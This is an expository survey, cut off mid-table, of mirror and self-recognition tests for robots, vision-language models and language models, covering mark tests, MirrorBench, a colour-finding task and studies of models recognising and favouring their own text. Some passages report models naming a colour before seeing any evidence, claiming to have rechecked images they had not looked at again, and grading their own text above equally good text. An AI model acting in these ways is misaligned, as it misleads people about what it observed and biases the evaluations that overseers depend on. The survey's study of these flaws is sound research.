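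Readers were probably ready to believe the headlines. The Stockholm School of Economics summarises an experiment in which people expected better service from a domestic robot if it could recognise itself, because they credited it with theory of mind and an ability to learn. In effect, they inferred a mind from mirror self-recognition, as Gallup did, even though the robot might be running a program like Nico's.

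### A robot that reaches for the mark

In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to do what Hart planned and then touch the mark. They divide the mark test into three tasks. The subject must identify the figure in the mirror as itself, notice something new on its face, and reach for that spot. They programmed Nao to do the last two and assumed that it had done the first.

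To learn its face, the robot looked at itself in a mirror while turning its head slightly. A neural network learned to predict the image of the face from the angles of the neck joints, using 800 pictures on the real robot. When someone sticks a coloured note on the face, the prediction is wrong at that spot. But predictions are always somewhat wrong around the eyes, where the light changes, so the program corrects for the usual error at each pixel:

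surprise = (error now − average error at that pixel) ÷ variance of the error at that pixel

Suppose a pixel on the cheek has an average error of 5 and a variance of 4, and one near the eye has an average error of 30 and a variance of 100. If both now have an error of 45, the cheek scores 10 and the eye 0.15, so the program picks the cheek. Without the correction, much of the face registered as surprising and the program could not isolate the mark. However, the correction makes the robot poor at noticing marks near its eyes.

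To teach the robot to reach, the researchers moved its arm and head by hand until its hand was near a mark, recorded the joint angles, and repeated this for marks in other places. A second, small network learned to convert a mark's position in the image into five joint angles. In the tests, the researchers used sticky notes of various colours and sizes and moved the note after each reach. After retraining, the method also worked on another Nao with a very different face covered in electronic skin. The paper reports how well the program detects marks added to simulated images, but for the real robots it gives only examples of reaching, with no success rate.

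Hoffmann and colleagues claim that their robot passes the test, "albeit side-stepping some of the components needed by engineering them". It lacks the component people usually care about, because it has no way to tell itself from a marked stranger. As they point out, a subject that sees a marked stranger and then checks its own face should not count as having passed. Their robot would presumably reach for its own face if it saw an identical Nao with a note on its forehead. Trained monkeys and cleaner wrasse did better in similar controls, leaving their own bodies alone when they saw a mark on another animal.

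Another robot study partly supplied the missing component. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Pablo Lanillos, Jordi Pages and Gordon Cheng had a robot learn, in front of a mirror, to predict what it would sense when it acted. The robot recognised itself by accumulating evidence that its predictions were right. If an engineer combined this program with the one that finds marks, the robot would match its movements, identify its own face and touch a mark it could see only in a mirror, which is nearly everything that an animal does to pass. Whether that would amount to self-recognition depends on the theory. Mitchell could count it as a pass if the robot also understood that mirrors reflect accurately, but Gallup could call it a simulation, as he and Anderson did with the trained monkeys.

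Building the robot also exposed a gap in the animal evidence. Nobody knows how a chimpanzee or a child gets from a spot in the mirror to a place on its face. It might locate the spot relative to its nose or mouth and then reach, or it might watch its hand in the mirror and guide it to the spot. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest recording where subjects look, whether they reach for the correct side of the face, and whether they correct a poor reach by touch. Testing them with a distorting mirror would show whether they guide the hand by its reflection, because if they do, the distortion would misdirect it.

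### Identical robots and imitators

A program that detects only whether something is moving fails when everything moves at once. Yi Zeng's group in Beijing tested robots in that situation. *BrainCog* (2022), a paper on the group's software, describes a test in which three identical-looking blue robots moved their arms at random in front of one mirror, and each had to find its own image. In training, each robot learned to associate the angle of its arm with the angle its camera detected. In the test, it predicted how its own movement should look and chose the image that matched best.

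Because the three robots look alike, a robot cannot recognise itself by appearance, and because they all move, it needs the angles as well as the timing. The designers supplied the method for measuring angles and the rule that the best match is the robot itself. A robot following that rule will always choose some image, even if its own is not in the mirror. Removing one robot's reflection from the display would be a useful control. Nico's program could already handle this because it has a category for other agents.

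Junichi Takeno's group at Meiji University in Japan programmed a robot to copy the movements of whatever it saw. They compared how closely its movements matched what it saw when it faced another robot and when it faced a mirror. A reflection matches best because it copies at once, while another robot takes time to respond. Takeno argued that agreement between perceiving and acting is the basis of consciousness. The designers had programmed both the copying and the measure of agreement, so the robot itself only compared delays, much as Nico did in 2004.

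Luc Steels and Michael Spranger (2008) were more interested in how a robot connects what an action looks like with its own ability to perform it. Their humanoid robots asked one another to carry out movements and invented names for them as they went. A robot that watches itself in a mirror can learn which motor commands produce which visible posture, and can then recognise that posture in others. These robots worked out much more for themselves, including the vocabulary, but the mirror was a teaching aid and they did not have to discover whose reflection it was.

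BBC News describes a robot called Qbo whose makers programmed it to respond to certain images of itself with the phrase "This is you, Qbo." Any picture-recognition program can do this if someone labels the pictures, as Qbo's makers did.

### Robots that reason in words

*MirrorBench* (2026), a paper about testing AI models in simulated rooms, separates robots that match sensations to movements from those that reason with logic or language. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues took the second approach in *Real robots that pass human tests of self-consciousness* (2015). Hoffmann and colleagues mention that Bringsjord's group had a Nao robot pass a mirror test by logical reasoning. The group's best-known test, however, did not use a mirror.

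The test comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2005 described a series of puzzles called the knowledge game and expected robots to fail the hardest one. Several players each receive a pill that either takes away the power of speech or does nothing, and both kinds feel the same. Someone asks the players which pill they got, and they have to be able to prove their answer. Bringsjord's group used three Nao robots and silenced two of them by pressing a button instead of giving them pills. The third robot said that it did not know. When it heard itself speak, it corrected its answer, because it could now prove that it had not received the silencing pill.

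The proof has three steps:

1. A player that received the silencing pill cannot speak.
2. I have just spoken.
3. So I did not receive the silencing pill.

The designers supplied the first step, along with a proof-search program and a logical language that has a symbol for the robot itself. The robot derived the conclusion, which is easy for such a program. The second step is harder because the robot must identify the voice it heard as its own. A record of its command to speak would not be enough, since a silenced robot could send the same command. The robot needs to connect its command with a sound that follows it. Nico's method would work for this with sound in place of sight, so the knowledge game depends on the same kind of matching as a robot's mirror test.

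Floridi meant his puzzle to be hard to solve without self-consciousness, so once a machine has solved it, one can conclude either that the machine is self-conscious or that the puzzle was easier than he thought. Bringsjord would not choose the first, at least in the sense of conscious experience, because he has long argued that machines cannot have it. The demonstration supports his modest claim that one can engineer the reasoning that passes such tests.

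Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, had a robot talk to itself. The program turns what the robot senses into symbols and words, asks itself questions about them, and infers from the answers whether the robot in the mirror is the one talking. Pipitone and Chella chose inner speech because psychologists such as Morin link it to self-reflection. An observer can follow the program's reasoning, which is an advantage over a matching program. But the program can reach the right answer only if its designers have given it concepts such as "robot" and "mirror", and rules that connect them. *MirrorBench* criticises robot studies in general for simplifying the test or giving the robot strong prior knowledge.

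### Robots controlled by large models

Recent robots get much of their knowledge from training data rather than hand-written rules. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) describes a mobile robot controlled by a language model that can also process images and other sensor data. The study did not use a mirror test. Instead, the model inferred from what the robot sensed as it moved that it was a robot, and described how it moved. The researchers present this as a first layer of selfhood from which higher forms of self-awareness might eventually emerge. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about robots, so it could answer "a robot" because that is the likeliest source of camera images and motion readings, as a person reading the same log would. Its description of its own movement is better evidence, provided the researchers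 check it against readings from a different body.

The most recent experiment tested a more basic ability, which is working normally near a mirror. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In simulation, the policies had success rates of 61 to 73 per cent across eight handling tasks without a mirror. They did worse with one mirror beside the table, with two mirrors, and with a mirrored tabletop. The success rate of one policy, Rex-M1 Preview, fell from 66.7 per cent to 4.2 per cent on the mirrored tabletop.

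Because a mirror is also an obstacle, the team replaced the upright mirrors with matt panels of the same size for two of the policies. In 120 matched pairs of attempts, one policy failed with the mirrors but not the panels 25 times, and with the panels but not the mirrors twice. For the other, the figures were 42 and three. The reflections therefore reduced success beyond the effect of the obstacle alone. Together with the overall success rates, these figures imply that the first policy succeeded 81 times out of 120 with nothing in the way, 41 times with the panels and 18 times with the mirrors. For the second, the numbers were 73, 47 and eight. The obstacle reduced the first policy's success more than the reflections did, while the reflections had the larger effect on the second. On the mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it in almost every attempt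 at three grasping tasks, and its success rate on them fell from 97.8 to 4.4 per cent.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 40 attempts per condition, one policy succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time without a mirror, 52.5 per cent with an upright mirror and 27.5 per cent on a mirrored tabletop. Another policy's success rate fell from 60 per cent to 30 and then 10.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the simulated robot by choosing movement tools, lost the fewest points, 10.8 on average. That estimate comes from only 40 attempts per condition and has a plausible range of 1.7 to 20 points. Astra touched the upright mirrors more than any other policy but seemed to adjust afterwards. When the team placed a T-shaped block against its own reflection, so that the two looked like one object, Astra pushed the block clear in all 15 attempts. In one arrangement,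 VPP2 hit the mirror nearly 12 times per attempt and hardly moved the block.

Despite the paper's title, none of these robots took the mark test. They had no mark to find and did not need to know which robot was in the mirror. Their mistakes resemble those of the hens that pecked at reflected food and the octopuses that first went for the reflected crab. Hart's Nico avoided such mistakes in 2012 because its designers had told it that it was looking into a mirror and given it the geometry. Telling the newer policies about the mirror did not reliably help. In a task where a panel hid the objects from the main camera but left their reflections visible, two policies never succeeded, with or without a hint. Astra succeeded in one of five attempts with the original instructions and in none with a short hint.

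The comparison with animals is also unequal. The octopuses and Gallup's chimpanzees had time to learn what a mirror does. Liu and colleagues kept each policy's training fixed, so the robots could not learn this, apart from what Astra could pick up within an attempt.

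## Vision-language models in front of a simulated mirror

In 2026, two research teams put vision-language models in front of simulated mirrors. Unlike Nico, whose engineers wrote the rules it used to tell itself from other people, these general-purpose models had no such rules written for them. Their training data very probably included many pictures of mirrors and accounts of Gallup's experiment, so a model may succeed by working out what the reflection shows or by imitating familiar descriptions of what subjects do in front of mirrors.

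*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* shows how much a model can fill in from its training. The robot ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received sensor readings under deliberately vague names. The model first called itself a "static sensing unit" but soon concluded that it was a mobile indoor robot. When the researchers cut off the camera, it routinely described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. The robot still had wheels, but without pictures of the ground, the model apparently took a drone to be the most likely source of the readings.

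### Reaching for a mark

In April 2026, a team at Shanghai AI Lab published *MirrorBench*, a benchmark that follows Gallup's procedure fairly closely. The simulated scene contains a body facing a mirror, a mark on the body, and a hand that the model controls. At each step the model receives a picture and moves the hand in one of six directions. It succeeds if the hand gets close enough to the mark within the step limit, which is the minimum number of steps needed plus ten. A wrong move uses two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so the model can make at most five and still succeed.

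Each scene appears at four levels, which differ only in what the researchers tell the model:

- **Level 0:** there is a mirror, and here is a pattern of reasoning to follow.
- **Level 1:** there is a mirror.
- **Level 2:** nothing about the mirror.
- **Level 3:** nothing about the mirror, and nothing to indicate that the mark is on the model's own body.

The team tested 18 models, along with people who had the same pictures and controls. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the people and four of the models.

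| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.9 | 24.2 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 9.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 30.8 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |

A program that moved the hand at random succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time. The best average, 17 per cent, comes entirely from the two levels at which the researchers mentioned the mirror. No model succeeded at Level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at Level 3, in 3 per cent of scenes (probably two of 66).

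The researchers regard Level 3 as the core of the mark test because the model has to infer that the marked figure in the mirror is itself. But reaching the mark is the goal of this task, whereas Gallup never asked his chimpanzees to touch anything. A model could succeed by working out the mark's real position from its reflection, much as the octopuses did with crabs, without representing the marked body as its own.

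Level 3 also reveals little about self-recognition. At Level 2, the models had the information that the mark was on their own body but not that they were looking at a mirror, and their success rate was already zero. Level 3 removed the information about the mark as well, which could hardly lower that rate.

### What else the task measures

Some of the failures are due to poor aim. At Level 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered on average 86 per cent of the distance to the mark at its closest point, but it reached the mark in only 44 per cent of attempts. A condition with no mirror and the mark in plain view would measure reaching alone, as a mark on the wrist does for a gorilla. *MirrorBench* has no such condition, since every scene includes a mirror.

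Poor aim does not explain the results at the higher levels. At Level 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the hand closer to the mark on 28 per cent of its steps, against 49 per cent for random movement, and finished about twice as far away as it had started. The researchers call this "mirror-self confusion", in which the model keeps steering towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one. The models saw the result of each move but were not given time to learn better.

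Vision-language models also have trouble with mirrors when there is no body to control. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked ten of them 14,140 questions about photographs containing mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. The models often misjudged whether an object was in direct view or only reflected, and failed to match reflections to the real objects. The researchers had marked the mirror's outline, so failing to notice it does not explain these errors.

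Vision-language models also struggle to tell left from right. When judging left and right from the point of view of the person in the picture, the best model in *MirrorQA* (2026) was right 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for people. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* attributes poor spatial reasoning in such models partly to misperceiving which way objects face, and partly to beliefs that drift from one step to the next. Any of these weaknesses could make a model fail a mirror test even if it can recognise itself.

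### Finding out one's own colour

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, May 2026) describes a task that needs no fine reaching. The model steers a simulated humanoid robot around a room and sees through its camera. The camera never directly shows the colour of the robot's body, so the model has to find it out from a mirror and then go to whichever of three cubes matches. It has 100 steps, and a random guess is right a third of the time.

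The team ran eight models through five conditions, with 21 episodes for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did best in the basic condition. The table shows in how many of its 21 episodes each outcome occurred.

| Condition | Right answer | Mirror in view before the answer | Named a colour before the mirror was in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 19 | 20 | 13 |
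| No mirror | 11 | 0 | 21 |
| Mirror, but a text states the wrong colour | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Mirror and one to six other moving robots | 14 | 21 | 10 |
| Cluttered room with partly blocked reflections | 10 | 21 | 0 |

The success rate in the first row is about 0.91. Qwen 3.6 Plus had the next highest rate, at 0.71, and the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, had a rate of 0.10.

Without a mirror, nothing in the room is supposed to reveal the colour. Claude still chose the right cube in 11 of 21 episodes (0.52), where guessing would average seven. Guessing would do at least this well about 6 per cent of the time, so the result could be luck, especially since Claude did best of the eight models tested. Something else in the room might also have revealed the colour. The researchers attribute the result to shortcuts or guessing.

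Claude gave eight more right answers with the mirror than in the control, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If Claude guessed as well as it did in the control whenever the mirror failed to help, it used the mirror successfully in about 80 per cent of episodes, fewer than the 0.91 alone would suggest.

Most of the other models scored below a third without the mirror, partly because they often chose no cube, which counted as a failure. Not choosing was sensible, since the instructions were to keep exploring when uncertain. GPT 5.1 chose at about step 98 on average and was right in four episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after about 15 steps and was right in eight.

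In the third condition, the researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, to tell the model it was a robot of a different colour. Claude's score fell to 0.14, although the mirror came into view in every episode. It named its true colour at any point in only six episodes. GPT 5.1 scored highest at 0.52, the same as in the basic condition.

Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably favour visual evidence over a false statement about themselves. But developers train chat models to give the system prompt special authority and to take on roles it assigns. Claude may have treated the false colour as part of a role, much as a board game player given the red counter takes red as their colour, whatever they are wearing. Putting the false statement on a sign in the room instead of in the system prompt would help to separate deference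 to the developer from distrust of the mirror.

### Other robots in the mirror

The condition with other robots comes closest to testing kinaesthetic-visual matching, because the researchers wanted the model to work out which reflection moved when it did. Claude was right in 14 episodes and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.

These scores are weak evidence of matching. At each step the model received the current picture, its position and a short written record of the previous step, but no earlier pictures, so it could compare movements only through words. In contrast, a physical humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) identified its own body among several by matching its sense of its own joints with what it saw. The simulated agent may have used the easier clue that someone standing squarely in front of a mirror sees themselves straight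 ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got only nine right in the basic condition, which should have been easier, so the differences between conditions partly reflect the small number of episodes.

In the cluttered room, every model except Claude fell to 0.24 or less, which the researchers attribute to a failure to cope with partly blocked reflections. They had also changed the task to "explore the room and observe distractor robots", with no mention of the model's own colour. They scored the required "identification" field in the model's reply as its final answer about itself, but a model could reasonably have thought the field was for the other robots. Most episodes ended without a committed answer, so the wording may have mattered more than the blocked reflections.

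### Colours named before any evidence

Ziliotto and colleagues measured how the models reached their answers as well as how often they were right. Their mirror consultation rate is the share of episodes in which the mirror came into view at least once before the model ended the episode. Despite the name, the rate includes episodes in which a model saw the mirror but didn't use it. Ministral had the mirror in view in 18 of its 21 basic episodes and chose the right cube in two.

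The confabulation rate measures how often the model names a colour for itself before the mirror has come into view, including when the mirror never appears. Answering "unknown" does not count. With no mirror in the room, Claude named a colour in all 21 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19. The task itself may be part of the cause, because the user's request was to "identify your own body color using mirror evidence" even in the room without a mirror, and the model had to fill in the "identification" field at every step.

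The rate is harder to interpret when there is a mirror. In the basic condition, Claude named a colour too early in 13 episodes. The published figures imply that the mirror later came into view in at least 12 of these, and that the first colour was wrong in only three. At least nine early claims were therefore right. Guessing among three colours would do that well less than once in 200 tries. But with other robots in the room, nine of Claude's ten early claims were wrong.

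One explanation is that the benchmark failed to record some early glimpses of the mirror. When Claude was alone in the room, any robot it glimpsed was itself, but among other robots it would often have named another robot's colour. The researchers may also have counted blank answers as claims in one measure but not the other. In either case, the rate overstates how often Claude made up a colour when a mirror was available. Missed glimpses cannot explain the results in the no-mirror condition. Counting blanks could inflate the figures there too, but Claude named its true colour at some point in 16 of those 21 episodes, so at least 16 contained a real claim.

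Models also make unsupported claims about what they have looked at. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying* tested this by swapping the picture while a model was reasoning about it. The models almost always kept describing the original, even just after saying they would look again. When a user told them to look again, the models' accuracy largely recovered. If agents in a mirror room behave the same way, a model's statement that it has checked its reflection is poor evidence that it has.

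### Comparing the two benchmarks

Both teams found that a model can have a mirror in view without using it, and that success depends heavily on what the researchers tell the model. *MirrorBench* concludes that current models lack the self-representation the task needs, while Ziliotto and colleagues think the stronger models can identify themselves in a mirror, though not reliably.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Choosing among three cubes is easier than steering a hand to a spot, and a guess is far more likely to succeed. Ziliotto and colleagues left the mirror unlabelled so that the model would have to discover it, but their instructions mentioned both "mirror evidence" and the model's own body. In that respect, their basic condition matches Level 1 of *MirrorBench*, where models also had some success. A version of the colour task without the word "mirror" would show whether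 Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do what every model failed to do at Level 2.

The models in *MirrorBench* date from 2023 to 2025, and those in the colour task from 2025 and early 2026. Both sets are older than GPT-6 Astra, the model whose performance dropped least when mirrors were involved in Liu and colleagues' handling tasks, so the scores are probably a poor guide to the best current models. If newer models have improved, they should begin to succeed at Level 2 of *MirrorBench* and stop naming a colour in the colour task when there is no mirror.

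## Language models asked which text is theirs

For language models that work mainly with text, researchers use the model's own writing in place of a reflection. They save a sample, show it to the model later, and ask whether the model wrote it. Most of them call success "self-recognition", but "own-text recognition" is more exact, because the test measures only whether a model can tell its own text from text by people or other models.

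### How far the comparison with a mirror goes

An animal can make an unusual movement and see whether its reflection does the same, but a language model cannot check a saved text this way. Asking a model which text is its own is therefore closer to showing a wrasse its photograph than to giving it a mirror. The wrasse that were shown photographs had first spent days with their reflections, whereas developers do not necessarily tell a language model which of the texts it learned from were its own.

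Unless the earlier conversation is still in its input, a language model has no memory of writing a text and can judge whether it did only from the text itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution" and compares it to a person knowing years later that they, not Van Gogh, painted a certain picture. The comparison overstates what the test shows, because most visitors to the person's house could also tell the picture from a Van Gogh, and that would not be self-recognition.

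Recognising one's own text differs from recognising one's face in a mirror because two models can write the same sentence, so even a model that knew its own style perfectly would make mistakes. The test also relies on a question, which a model might answer "yes" or "no" out of habit, whereas Gallup could observe what his chimpanzees did without being asked. Finally, the basic test has no equivalent of the mark on the chimpanzee's face, so the model does not use the text to learn anything new about itself.

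### Choosing between two texts

The best-known early results come from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers use the word "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. The three models summarised news articles that also had human-written summaries. In a test format called pair presentation, each model then saw its own summary of an article and one by a person or another model, and had to say which was its own.

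Models often favour a text because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the model's confidence. GPT-4 scored 73.5 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. All three models did best when the other summary was written by a person. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

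Across the questions about authorship and similar ones about quality, swapping the order of the texts changed GPT-4's choice in 25 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5's in 58 per cent. Llama 2 changed its choice in 89 per cent of cases, so it was mostly choosing by position.

Another possible explanation for Llama 2's difficulty with stronger models is that a model asked for its own text picks the better one. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for this with a test based on security questions, such as asking a customer to name their kindergarten teacher. Each of ten models wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

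Some of the questions were well chosen, such as a request to invent a person, object or idea with three unique powers, which leaves room for a distinctive style. Others could hardly work, such as asking how many times the letter "e" occurs in a sentence. That question has one right answer, so a model could recognise its own answer only if it was wrong in a characteristic way.

Davidson and colleagues had each model make more than 45,000 choices and found that the models did not consistently recognise their own text. Some models beat chance, but others scored well below it, reliably choosing another model's answer. Weaker models chose the answers of stronger models, and stronger models chose their own. The resulting order resembled public rankings of model capability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred,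 without mentioning authorship.

A strong model that always chooses the best answer will often choose its own, and so appear to recognise itself. The summaries study may have the same problem, since the three models tended to rate human summaries below model-written ones, and also found human summaries the easiest to tell apart from their own.

### Favouring one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues studied own-text recognition because developers use language models to grade the work of other models, and a judge that favours its own writing is biased. A model shows own-text preference when it rates its own texts above texts that people consider equally good. In the summaries study, 20 people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 per cent of the time. GPT-4's own ratings favoured its summaries by a wider margin.

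The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick their own summary from a pair. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to a straight line.

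In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with a source, sometimes a false one. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Llama 2 did not show a clear effect, and neither did any model on the other collection. The effect shows that a statement about authorship can change a model's rating, but not that models work out authorship when there is no label.

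The fine-tuning evidence has a weakness too. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as judging length or counting vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the link is not a by-product of training on authorship. But the result would also be expected if models used the same preference to answer "which did you write?" and "which is better?" A model that has learned to pick longer texts, for example, might pick the longer text in answer to both questions.

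They also checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, which would explain a growing preference for them. It had not, as models on average slightly preferred the summaries written before training.

Bai and colleagues, who ran the largest yes-or-no test, think it more likely that models favour a text because its style is familiar than because it is theirs. The bias is equally harmful either way when a model is used as a judge, but researchers studying self-recognition need to know which explanation is right, and the 2024 experiments do not settle that.

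### Judging a single text

In individual presentation, the model sees one text and says whether it is its own. Panickssery and colleagues also ran this test, recording how confident each model was that it had written the text. Llama 2's confidence averaged about 0.72 whoever the writer was. GPT-3.5 also claimed almost any text as its own. GPT-4's confidence was low, averaging 0.04 for its own summaries, 0.01 for people's and 0.20 for Llama 2's.

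In October 2025, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues gave ten newer models a test of this kind in *Know Thyself?*. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and answered yes or no to whether it had written each one.

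Nine in ten of the texts were by other models, so a model that always answered that a text was not its own would be right 90 per cent of the time. Most of the ten models did worse than that, and none did better. Their average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones.

These figures are easy to misread in both directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that four models each judge 100 texts of their own and 900 by others. The hit rate is the share of its own texts that a model claims, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other texts that it claims. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of text equal weight:

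balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

| Model | Own texts claimed | Other texts claimed | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, claims nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B, claims everything | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| C, rarely claims a text | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 89.6% | 5% | 1% | 52% |
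| D, often claims a text | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 78% | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Model A has the highest accuracy but cannot tell its own texts from others. Only Model D can do so reasonably well, yet its accuracy is 12 points lower than it would get by always answering no. Accuracy therefore does not show whether a model can recognise its own text, even when it is close to 90 per cent.

Several models in the study behaved like models A and C. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4 per cent. With yes-or-no answers, a model can score that low only by claiming at least 786 of the 900 texts written by others.

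Bai and colleagues also report F1, a score that falls when a model misses its own texts or claims other people's. None of the ten models reached 30 per cent, so all did worse than model D, which would score 35 per cent. Model B would score 18 per cent by claiming everything. But a model that claimed 40 of its own texts and 180 of the others would have an F1 of only 25 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent. The scores therefore rule out good recognition, but some of the models could still have a weak ability to recognise their own texts.

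In a further task, each model had to name the writer from a list of the ten. The models were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, when chance was 10 per cent. Nearly all their answers were GPT or Claude models (97.7 per cent on the long texts), although these had written only 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it would have scored perfectly if tested only on its own writing.

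Some of the models' reasoning suggests that the test was measuring something other than their ability to recognise their own text. GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because it thought it unwise to claim authorship without certainty. On another occasion it dismissed "gpt-5" as an option because, as far as it knew, no such model had been released. Bai and colleagues mention that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness. If so, a low hit rate would reflect company policy more than ability.

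### One text or two

Models are usually better at recognising their own writing when shown two texts than when shown one. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three small models, versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, on single texts. The texts were answers by people, ChatGPT or the models themselves to questions on subjects such as medicine and law, and each model judged whether it had written them. Average accuracy was 39 per cent for Qwen and 49 per cent for the other two, when guessing would give about 50. The researchers did not run the pair test on these models, and relied on earlier studies for the claim that models succeed at it.

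Zhou and colleagues think that the models detect the difference between their own text and other text but lose this information before they answer. By altering the models' activations, they raised the average scores to between 66 and 88 per cent. The method relied on labelled examples of each model's own text, so the higher scores are partly due to information the researchers supplied.

A formula that Davidson and colleagues used to compare tests with different numbers of answers gives a simpler reason to expect a gap. It assumes that a model gives each text a score and picks the text with the highest score. Scores for other writers' texts average 0, scores for the model's own texts average X, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If X is 1, the model will be right 76 per cent of the time with two texts and 49 per cent of the time with five.

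With a single text, the model has no second score for comparison, so it needs a cut-off above which it says yes. The best cut-off, halfway between the two averages, gives a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent. A model that says yes only to scores above 3 would say yes to 2 per cent of its own texts and 0.1 per cent of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 51 per cent. The same ability can therefore produce 76 per cent in one study and 51 per cent in another.

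However, caution cannot explain why Qwen was right only 32 per cent of the time, far below chance, when the other texts were Llama's. If the two kinds of text were equally common, Qwen must have claimed Llama's answers more often than its own or given replies that counted as neither yes nor no.

Not every study finds that models fail when shown a single text. In *Investigating the Ability of LLMs to Recognize Their Own Writing*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery reported 58 to 83 per cent accuracy on texts presented one at a time.

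### Length, formatting, quality and style

A model can often pick out its own text without recognising itself in any meaningful sense. The simplest way is to look for its name. Davidson and colleagues removed answers in which a model mentioned itself or its maker, which meant discarding many questions.

That filter does not remove formatting. On a few questions, some models identified their own answers more than 90 per cent of the time, and these answers often had an unusual layout, a refusal or a habitual opening. Llama 3 70B, for example, tended to compliment the user or sound excited about the question. A model could learn to recognise its answers by such a habit, but any other reader could learn to do the same.

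The effects of length are less predictable. Claude 3 Opus preferred the last answer in a list and Llama 3 8B the first, and longer answers strengthened these preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro beat chance only when the combined length of the two answers was moderate. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their test with answers limited to 100 or 250 words, models still preferred stronger models' answers. Panickssery and colleagues removed some formatting differences by giving all the summaries the same style of punctuation and initial capitals.

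The quality of a text can mislead a model into claiming it as well as disowning it. Bai and colleagues read explanations from four of their models and found that the models associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked what it was, GLM described itself as Claude in half the trials. If it identifies as Claude and associates Claude with good writing, that could lead it to claim any good text.

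The broadest shortcut is to notice that a machine wrote the text. In the self-recognition task of *AwarenessBench*, a model continues a short passage and then has to tell its continuation from the original human one. A model can do this by knowing that it is an AI and recognising which text reads like AI writing. Current models are very good at telling AI writing from human writing. In a sample put together in November 2026 for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled all the human texts and 96 per cent of those that an AI had written from its own ideas.

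### Current models and the disagreement between studies

Desai and colleagues also asked models which AI had written a text, without giving them a list to choose from. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The table shows how often five models named the right company and how often they named the exact model.

| Model asked | Right company, texts by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI models | Right company, texts by other companies' models | Exact model, all texts |
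|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
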